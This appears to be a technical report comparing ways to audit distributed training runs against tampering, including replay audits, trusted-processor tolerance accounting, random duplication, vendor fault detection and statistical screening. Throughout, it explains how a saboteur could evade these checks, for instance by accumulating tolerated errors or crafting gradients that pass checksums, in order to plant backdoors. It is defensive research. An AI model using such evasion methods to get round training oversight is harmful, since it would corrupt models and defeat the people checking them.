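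Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every example of the comparison batch. The value of w₂ has no effect on the output, the loss or either gradient. A worker could change w₂ from 1 to 100 and every gradient difference would still be zero, although a verifier who compared the weights would notice the change.

A backdoor works in much the same way, because it affects only unusual inputs. The worker also knows the comparison batch beforehand, since OVIG's public plan determines it. Su and colleagues did not test an attack that exploits this. The obvious remedy is for the verifier to compare the weights as well, which takes little extra work because it already has both versions.

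Checking only a sample of the gradient differences may also let some tampering through. Sorting all 24.9 million differences takes 7.3 seconds per check, so Su and colleagues draw 200,000 of them at random, which takes 0.035 seconds. If tampering affected only ten gradient entries, the sample would include at least one of them about 8% of the time. But changing a weight usually affects many gradient entries, so the risk of missing it is lower than it would be in a comparison of weights.

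The tests also cover only part of what a worker might do. In the cost test and the main Qwen3-4B tests, the worker trained 24.9 million parameters, less than 1% of the model, and had to return the rest unchanged. Honest replays stayed within the limits when about one billion parameters were trainable, but Su and colleagues report no attacks at that size. Their security claims also don't cover the optimizer state. The 0% success rate applies only to the attacks they tried, and only on intervals that the verifiers opened.

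### What does the audit cost?

For Su and colleagues' million-step run with five verifiers, the table gives the extra computation compared with the same run without verification:

| Steps per interval | φ = 1% | φ = 5% | φ = 10% | φ = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 721% | 1,547% | 2,580% | 3,612% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 28.9% | 52.6% | 76.4% |
| 500 | 4.2% | 16.7% | 32.2% | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.5% | 15.1% | 29.7% | 44.2% |
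| 2,000 | 3.1% | 14.3% | 28.4% | 42.4% |

Single-step intervals are slow to verify. Judging by the figures, a verifier spends almost five seconds on each interval loading checkpoints, checking hashes and comparing gradients, while a training step takes about 0.12 seconds. The worker also has to hash a checkpoint after every step, which takes about five times as much computation as the training.

The 14.3% for φ = 5% and 2,000-step intervals is surprisingly low. Five verifiers each replay 5% of the steps, or 25% of the training in total. The table implies that the whole run took about 32.6 hours, so replaying 25% at the worker's speed would take 8.2 hours, but Su and colleagues report 4.58 hours for the verifiers. The verifiers would have to replay steps almost twice as fast as the worker trained, and the paper doesn't explain how.

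Their prices suggest the higher figure. They price the five verifiers' work at $6.20, about 25% of the $24.34 used in their deposit calculation, which is probably the price of the whole run. A coordinator should therefore budget for about 25% extra computation with five verifiers, or about 5% with one verifier it trusts.

Longer intervals also reduce storage, from 90.6 tebibytes with single-step intervals to 46.5 gibibytes with 2,000-step intervals. These figures are for plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state to save. Su and colleagues calculate that the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take up 1,149 times as much space in the same setting.

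### Why small errors can add up

Each check takes the starting weights of its interval as given, so a saboteur can use the full allowed difference again in every interval. Suppose rounding moves a weight by 0.001 in each step, up or down at random. The total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 10,000 steps the weight is typically off by about 0.1. A saboteur who moves the weight by 0.001 in the same direction at every step shifts it by 10.

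OVIG's percentile limits can't distinguish tampering from normal numerical error, because they depend only on the size of each difference, not on its sign or which gradient entry it belongs to. A saboteur can therefore imitate the normal spread of errors while choosing which entry each error goes in.

Later training may undo tampering that makes the model worse at its task, but it is less likely to undo a backdoor that ordinary data never triggers. Yao and colleagues found that small permitted errors did not build up as they passed through a finished model. But their result covers only a single pass, and each training step starts from the weights that all earlier steps produced.

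In the targeted attack on Qwen3-4B, 100 steps of tampering under OVIG closed about 0.0014% of the gap between the two answers in the median example. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would close roughly 14% of the gap, too little to change the answer in that example.

The single-step distance test does worse. It let the attacker raise the wrong answer's score by an average of 0.00013 in 100 steps. At that rate, the rise would reach 1.3 after a million steps. Without any check, a rise of 0.62 was enough for 86% of the attacks to succeed. Growth is unlikely to stay exactly proportional over such a long run, but a 0% success rate after 100 steps is weak evidence that the attacks would still fail after a million.

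### Keeping an account of tolerated differences

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (September 2026) describes a protocol that limits how much these small errors can add up to. The protocol relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner can't tamper with. The GPU computes the gradients, while the trusted processor keeps the weights and the optimizer state. The protocol is meant for private training, which caps the length of each example's gradient at a fixed value C and adds noise to the average. It measures deviations in units of C.

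After the GPU has submitted a gradient, the trusted processor decides at random, with a probability of 10%, whether to recompute it. What happens next depends on the size of the difference. For RoBERTa, a language model, the rules are:

- If the difference is at most 0.0016, the processor adds it to a running total. It stops the run when the total exceeds 0.088.
- If the difference is larger, the processor recomputes the gradient with 64-bit numbers to reduce its own rounding errors. It accepts a remaining difference of up to 0.0119 but counts each such case, and stops the run after more than 25.
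- If the remaining difference is larger still, it stops the run immediately.

A worker whose gradients are always wrong by 0.0016 would reach the limit on the running total after 56 checks. If 10% of steps are checked, this takes about 560 steps, by which time the errors add up to 0.9.

A saboteur can do better by mixing small and larger deviations, but only up to a point. The protocol's designers prove that deviations within the tolerance can exceed a certain total without stopping the run in at most 5% of cases. Without the running total and the counter, a saboteur could use the largest accepted difference in every step:

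| | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the longest run | 15,330 | 6,570 | 5,000 |
| Largest accepted difference per step | 0.0119 | 0.0049 | 0.0015 |
| Possible total without the account | 182 | 32 | 7.3 |
| Limit with the account | 5.48 | 9.50 | 2.51 |

In tests on the two language models, one unit of tolerated deviation had about the same effect as replacing one gradient with a forged one of length C. The limit for RoBERTa therefore allows the equivalent of five or six forged gradients, in addition to any in steps that the processor doesn't check.

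Whether five forged gradients can do harm depends on the attacker's aim. In the protocol's attack tests, the attackers tried to recover accuracy lost to private training. Fifty forged gradients raised the model's scores by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was 2.3 points. The tests don't show how many forged gradients an attacker would need to plant a backdoor.

The limit on the running total must also allow for honest rounding errors, which add to the total because the processor sums their sizes regardless of direction. In the worst calibration run for GPT-2, honest errors would have used 73% of the allowed total on average. A longer run needs a higher limit, which also gives a saboteur more room to tamper.

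At a check rate of 10%, the protocol made training on language tasks take 4.4–14.9% longer, while running everything on the trusted processor would have taken 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary training. The percentages measure elapsed time, so they leave out most of the work that 64 processor cores did in the background. At a check rate of 15%, the cores could no longer keep up on the larger models, and training took up to 30.2% longer.

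*Trusting What You Cannot See* also uses a trusted processor, but it recomputes selected layers over selected steps, so each check needs less memory. It too accepts small numerical differences.

Some of the numerical difference between a GPU and an ordinary processor may be avoidable. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. In *ReplayAudit*'s tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, 2,100 whole training steps matched exactly. When steps match exactly, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, so a saboteur has no allowed error to build up over many steps.

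## What detection would each method buy in a large training cluster, and at what cost?

Suppose 1,024 data-parallel workers train a model for 100,000 steps, for a total of 102.4 million worker-steps. One worker is dishonest and returns a false gradient in m of the steps. The model has 1.6 billion parameters, so its weights take 3.2 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, and a full checkpoint with Adam's running averages takes 19.2 gigabytes.

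The coordinator could have every worker-step done two or three times, duplicate a random share of worker-steps, replay a random share of whole steps with all 1,024 gradients, or replay random intervals of 1,000 steps. The table gives the chance of catching the worker at least once. All its figures are calculated from the formulas for random checks and assume that recomputation always exposes a false gradient.

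| Method | m = 1 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies of everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Duplicating 1% of worker-steps | 1% | 63.4% | above 99.99% | 1% |
| Duplicating 5% of worker-steps | 5% | 99.4% | above 99.99% | 5% |
| Replaying 1% of whole steps | 1% | 63.4% | above 99.99% | 1% |
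| Replaying 5% of whole steps | 5% | 99.4% | above 99.99% | 5% |
| Replaying 1% of intervals | 1% | 1–100% | 1–100% | 1% |
| Replaying 5% of intervals | 5% | 5–100% | 5–100% | 5% |

Only full duplication reliably catches a single false gradient. If a worker tampers 100 times, duplicating 5% of worker-steps is almost as likely to catch it at least once and takes a twentieth of the extra work.

The range for intervals is wide because the chance of detection depends on where the worker tampers. The run has only 100 intervals, so a 1% audit replays one of them. This audit is certain to catch a worker that tampers once in every interval, but has only a 1% chance of catching one that tampers in a single interval.

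The methods also differ in how quickly they detect a problem. Redoing 1% of the work takes about ten workers' worth of computing throughout the run, and redoing 5% takes about 51. Ten verifiers can recheck ten worker-steps while the next training step runs. Replaying one whole step takes them about as long as 100 training steps, and replaying a single 1,000-step interval would take them as long as the entire run. The delays below are also calculations, and they assume that training continues during the checks.

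| Method | Extra storage | Delay from tampering to alarm, if a check hits | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | None | None | The partner is honest, and someone else settles who is wrong |
| Three copies | None | None | At most one of the three is wrong |
| Sampled worker-steps | 3.2 GB for the previous weights | About one step | The worker can't predict the checks |
| Sampled whole steps | 19.2 GB per step awaiting replay | About 100 steps at 1%, 20 at 5% | Same, and the replay adds gradients in the original order |
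| Sampled intervals | 1.9 TB for 100 checkpoints | About 100,000 steps at 1%, 20,000 at 5% | Same, and the worker spreads its tampering |

All 1,024 workers could replay an interval in the time it takes to run 1,000 steps, but training would have to stop meanwhile. An audit after the run also needs every worker's commitments, which total 102.4 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or only 3.3 gigabytes.

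### Worker-steps or whole steps?

Checking 1% of worker-steps and replaying 1% of whole steps both take 1.024 million gradient computations. They are equally likely to catch a single dishonest worker, because each of its false gradients has a 1% chance of being checked under either method.

The difference appears when several workers tamper in the same step. If ten of them do, a coordinator who samples worker-steps has ten chances to pick a false gradient, while one who samples whole steps has to pick that particular step. With trusted verifiers, the chances of detection are:

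| Workers tampering in one step | 1% of worker-steps | 1% of whole steps | 5% of worker-steps | 5% of whole steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% | 40.1% | 5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1% | 99.4% | 5% |

When a whole-step replay checks a sabotaged step, it exposes all ten workers at once, so both methods find the same number of false gradients on average. But a group of saboteurs that needs to spoil only one step would much prefer the whole-step audit, because it is less likely to catch any of them.

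Replaying whole steps also repeats the averaging and the weight update, which a check of single gradients assumes are correct. To check the averaging separately, the coordinator would have to collect all 1,024 gradients, or 3.3 terabytes for one step. Checking the averaging may matter little for hardware faults, since Lei and colleagues traced faults to computation and memory but found none in the communication between GPUs.

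### The slowdown that every step pays

Exact replay requires deterministic training, and any slowdown from that affects all 100,000 steps, no matter how few the coordinator audits. If determinism makes training 10% slower, auditing 1% of steps brings the total overhead to 11.1%, and auditing 5% brings it to 15.5%.

The slowdown may be much smaller than the rough estimate of 10%, which is based on the speed of attention alone. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference in step time of less than 0.01% in ByteDance's production training. Their figure is the better guide to what is achievable on identical chips because it covers complete training steps. However, ByteDance's engineers wrote their own deterministic versions of several operations, so a laboratory using standard software may see a larger slowdown.

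If auditors must be able to use any hardware, the slowdown adds far more time than the audit. At OPEN-1B's factor of 6.7, the run would take 570% more time even without an audit, and a 1% audit would add another 6.7% of the original time. A coordinator can avoid the slowdown by accepting results within a tolerance, but small errors could then go undetected.

### When a worker is a group of accelerators

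A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so suppose each of the 1,024 workers is a group of 64 accelerators, or 65,536 in total. The percentages in the first table stay the same, but replaying one worker-step now requires a matching group of 64. A 1% audit takes about 650 accelerators, and a 5% audit takes about 3,300.

The smallest permanent audit uses one spare group to recheck one worker-step during every training step, an audit fraction of 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. The group would have a 9% chance of catching a worker that tampers 100 times and a 62% chance of catching one that tampers 1,000 times.

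Checkpoint storage grows with model size. At 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of a 225.8-billion-parameter model, the size of Poolside's Laguna M.1, takes up 2.7 terabytes, and 100 take up 271 terabytes. A spare group that receives every weight update along with the workers doesn't have to load these checkpoints, which is another reason to check during the run.

Replaying the work on fewer GPUs can change the result. Zheng and colleagues ran the same training configuration on 64 and on 128 GPUs, and the change in scale altered the loss more than a defective GPU did. The software splits the model differently and merges different operations at each scale. Even with the same number of GPUs, a failed network card can change the order in which the communication software adds gradients, so ByteDance keeps that order constant for the whole run.

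Hardware failures create a similar problem for a later audit. They interrupted the training of *Gemini 2.5* several times an hour, and the system continued with fewer chips until replacements were ready. An auditor would need a record of which chips were working at each step.

A mismatch also identifies only the group, not which of its 64 accelerators was wrong. Hashing more intermediate results would narrow this down, but Zheng and colleagues found that the slowdown rises steeply:

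| Where the software computes hashes | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|
| Where GPUs exchange data | 4.3% |
| After every layer | 36.6% |
| After every operation | 683.9% |

It therefore makes sense to hash only the exchanged data at first and compute the finer hashes when replaying a group already under suspicion.

If the model's layers are divided into stages on different accelerators, a verifier could also recompute a single stage. With 16 equal stages, this would take four accelerators instead of 64. But the group would have to commit to the data it passes between stages, and someone would have to store that data until the check. The verifier would also take the stage's input as given, so it would detect tampering only if it picked the stage where the tampering happened.

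### The cost of finding out late

By the time a delayed audit finds a false gradient, it has already changed the weights, and every later step has built on them. Xia and colleagues note that the effects of some hardware errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. A coordinator can't count on the effects of deliberate tampering to fade, so the safe response is to return to a checkpoint from before the first false gradient and retrain from there.

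Suppose the worker starts tampering at the beginning of the run and does so every 100 steps, which would make 1,000 times in all. At φ = 1%, it gets through 100 tampered steps on average before a check hits, so the coordinator has to redo about 9,900 steps. The table adds this retraining to the computation for the audit, again by calculation:

| Method | Steps to redo | Audit and retraining together |
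|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 0 | 100% |
| 1% of worker-steps | 9,900 | 10.9% |
| 5% of worker-steps | 1,900 | 6.9% |
| 1% of whole steps | 10,000 | 11.0% |
| 5% of whole steps | 1,900 | 6.9% |
| 1% of intervals | 100,000 | 101% |
| 5% of intervals | 37,000 | 42% |

The 5% audit takes less compute overall than the 1% audit here because it catches the worker sooner. Checking intervals detects the worker late because the first sampled interval ends, on average, about 17,000 steps into the run, and 51 verifiers then need another 20,000 steps to replay it. With a 1% audit, the alarm comes after training has finished.

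These totals apply only to a run under attack. If p is the probability of such an attack, the expected total for sampled worker-steps is roughly

φ + p · 0.001/φ

where 0.001 is the gap between tampered steps as a share of the run. The total is smallest when φ is the square root of 0.001p. That is 3.2% if an attack is certain, but only 0.3% if one run in 100 suffers an attack. At 0.3%, the worker would escape detection about 4% of the time. The formula also counts nothing except computation, so a coordinator who fears a backdoor should check more than it recommends.

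The coordinator has to find the first false gradient before it can decide how far to roll back training. Rechecking every gradient the guilty worker submitted takes 100,000 gradient computations, or 0.1% of the run. If the weights from those steps are gone, the coordinator has to replay whole stretches of training or go back to the start.

Recent states are easier to keep. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* describes systems that store each GPU's checkpoint in the memory of other GPUs, so that a replacement GPU can read it without waiting for ordinary storage. This suits an audit that runs a step or two behind the training, but one that runs 20,000 steps behind still needs the checkpoints on disk.

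### How companies find chips that miscalculate

Companies already recompute parts of their training runs, mainly to find defective hardware. Meta (2025) estimates about one silent fault per thousand devices, which would mean about 65 in a cluster of 65,536 accelerators. It warns that the effects of corrupted gradients can take weeks or months to appear.

Google designs its systems to support replay. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists strict deterministic repeatability among the five features that make these machines dependable. In earlier large runs, engineers could take many hours to find a faulty chip and then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps. The Gemini 2.5 system compared checksums from each chip when it replayed a suspicious step, which identified a chip with intermittent faults within a few minutes.

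About 4.5% of all computed steps in that run were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model, so a 5% audit would repeat about as much work as Google already repeats for other reasons.

Meta describes a method closer to a random audit, in which shadow machines repeat training steps at random points in the run. If their results differ from the originals, training stops and engineers examine only the machines involved. Meta says this requires major changes to the training software and more data traffic, but gives no figures for how often it repeats steps or what it has found.

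ByteDance has published more. Lei and colleagues start with checks that take little computation, such as one for matrix multiplication. To check the product of two matrices, the GPU adds up each row of the result and compares the sum with one that it can calculate from the inputs:

- The rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), multiplied by a matrix with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), give (19, 22) and (43, 50).
- The sums of these results are 41 and 93.
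- The rows of the second matrix add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying the first matrix by these two numbers also gives 41 and 93.

For large matrices, the second route takes far less work than the multiplication itself. If the sums differ by more than rounding error could cause, the GPU repeats the suspicious part when it would otherwise be idle. Lei and colleagues also use work that training repeats anyway. To save memory, a GPU often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later in the same step, so the software can compare hashes of the two versions. Comparing hashes found 12 of their 18 incidents.

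| | What the system recomputes | Published result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Whole steps with suspicious metrics | 6% of replays revealed real faults | 0.25% of steps |
| ByteDance, Lei and colleagues | Suspicious operations, plus work that training repeats anyway | 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours | 0.86% slowdown |
| ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues | The steps around a visible failure | 40 faulty GPUs | 1.1–3.9% slowdown, fewer than 100 steps per diagnosis |

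All figures in this table come from the companies' own systems. Only three of Lei and colleagues' 18 incidents caused a visible failure in training, so a system that detects only visible failures would have missed the other 15.

Zheng and colleagues' system starts only after a problem becomes visible. It then splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same data and compares hashes where one stage of the model passes data to the next. The training job can resume within an hour without the suspicious machines, while engineers look for the defective GPU separately.

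Before they had this system, rare faults were very expensive. Zheng and colleagues estimated the retraining and recorded the work of diagnosis, both as a share of a full training run:

| How often the fault visibly affects the loss | Retraining | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.51% | 29% |
| 0.01% | 1.51% | 290% |

At the lowest rate, finding one defective GPU took as much computation as training nearly three complete models, because engineers had to repeat the work until the fault happened again.

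### Why a saboteur is harder to catch than a faulty chip

These systems find real faults in clusters larger than any in which researchers have tested defences against sabotage. But they rely on differences between a defective chip and a human saboteur.

A faulty chip keeps failing, and every fault that Lei and colleagues confirmed recurred on the same GPU after anywhere from seconds to days. A chip that corrupts one step in 1,000 will do so about 100 times in 100,000 steps, so a detector can miss the first 50 errors and still catch a later one. A saboteur, however, may need to corrupt only one step and can then stop.

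A saboteur also knows what the checks test. In the matrix example, he could change the first row of the result from (19, 22) to (18, 23), which still sums to 41 and passes the check. A random fault is very unlikely to produce two errors that cancel out. If he controls the machine, he can instead let the check finish and then change the gradient, because the check runs on the worker's own GPU.

Replaying steps after a visible problem fails for a different reason. Google's 6% is the share of suspicious steps that contained real faults. It doesn't measure errors in the 99.75% of steps that nobody repeated, and a saboteur would try to keep his steps among those. Zheng and colleagues' system would also miss a saboteur who computed honestly during both replays, because it compares two new replays with each other. To expose him, the verifier has to compare a replay with the result that the worker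 committed to in the original run.

The companies' detection rates don't apply to a saboteur either, because neither team tested a worker that was trying to avoid detection. Zheng and colleagues' system identified all the defective GPUs in their production test, but that test included only GPUs whose defects they had already confirmed. When they injected faults, it found 91%. Lei and colleagues looked for missed faults by repeating whole training tasks and investigating unexplained crashes, and found one more defective GPU.

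Deterministic training, quick hashing and replay already work on thousands of accelerators, so a company could add randomly chosen checks to a system it has built to detect faulty chips.

### Can statistics replace recomputation?

*SENTINEL*, published in March 2026, argues that duplication wastes too much of a cluster. It instead places trusted verifiers between workers that each hold some of a model's layers. The verifiers keep moving averages of the layer outputs passed forward and the gradients passed back. If a worker's output or gradient is too far from the average, the verifier counts a violation. A worker is banned after five violations, or immediately for an extreme deviation.

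The verifiers don't repeat any of the workers' computation, so they can run on ordinary processors. *SENTINEL* prices a verifier at $0.154 an hour and a worker with a GPU at $1.212. In its comparison, the cluster processes 12,966 tokens per second with verifiers and 6,483 with full duplication. The second figure is exactly half the first, so it is a calculation, not a measurement. Duplication has a perfect F1 score in this comparison, and *SENTINEL* has 89.5%.

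It objects that random checks may come too late. In its tests without any defence, workers that sent carefully chosen noise instead of their real outputs raised the final loss from 3.8 to 7.7. The verifiers banned such workers after six or seven steps. A 5% random check would need 20 steps on average to catch a worker that tampers in every step, and a 1% check would need 100.

Duplicating 5% of worker-steps leaves the cluster at about 95% of its normal speed, so the objection about extra computation applies only to duplicating everything. *SENTINEL* catches crude attacks faster than random duplication does, but it is slower against subtler ones. When attackers added noise to the gradients, it needed between 102 and 230 steps on average to ban those it caught, and it missed more than a fifth of the attackers. The comparison with random duplication is only approximate because *SENTINEL*'s attackers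 took turns.

*SENTINEL* caught none of the workers that reversed the sign of every gradient or flipped 1%, 10% or 30% of the signs at random. The final loss under these attacks was 3.89–3.99, compared with 3.82 without an attack. *SENTINEL* argues that the attacks it misses do little harm, and these did much less damage than the crude attacks. But a verifier who recomputed any one of these gradients would have detected the error immediately.

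The paper's own mathematics leaves room for a careful saboteur. It proves that a worker can stay undetected as long as the size of its error is at most

τ / (L(1 + γ))

where τ is the verifier's threshold, γ is the share of malicious workers, and L is how strongly the verifier's measure reacts to an error. With L = 1 and a quarter of the workers malicious, that is 0.8τ. The paper also proves that errors below the threshold can move the end of training only a limited distance from a normal solution, in proportion to τ. This is a useful guarantee against workers who want to ruin the model. It is much less useful against a backdoor, which needn't affect the loss, and *SENTINEL* lists backdoors among the threats it doesn't address.

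The threshold must also be much looser than a replay's tolerance, because signals from honest workers vary from batch to batch. A worker that reports 1.5 instead of 1.8 could easily pass, and only recomputing its work would expose the false value.

Since screening takes little computation, a coordinator can screen every step and also recompute a random sample. Screening would stop crude attacks within a few steps, before a random check is likely to catch them. The sample should stay random, because if suspicion determined the sample, a worker that imitates normal statistics would escape both checks.
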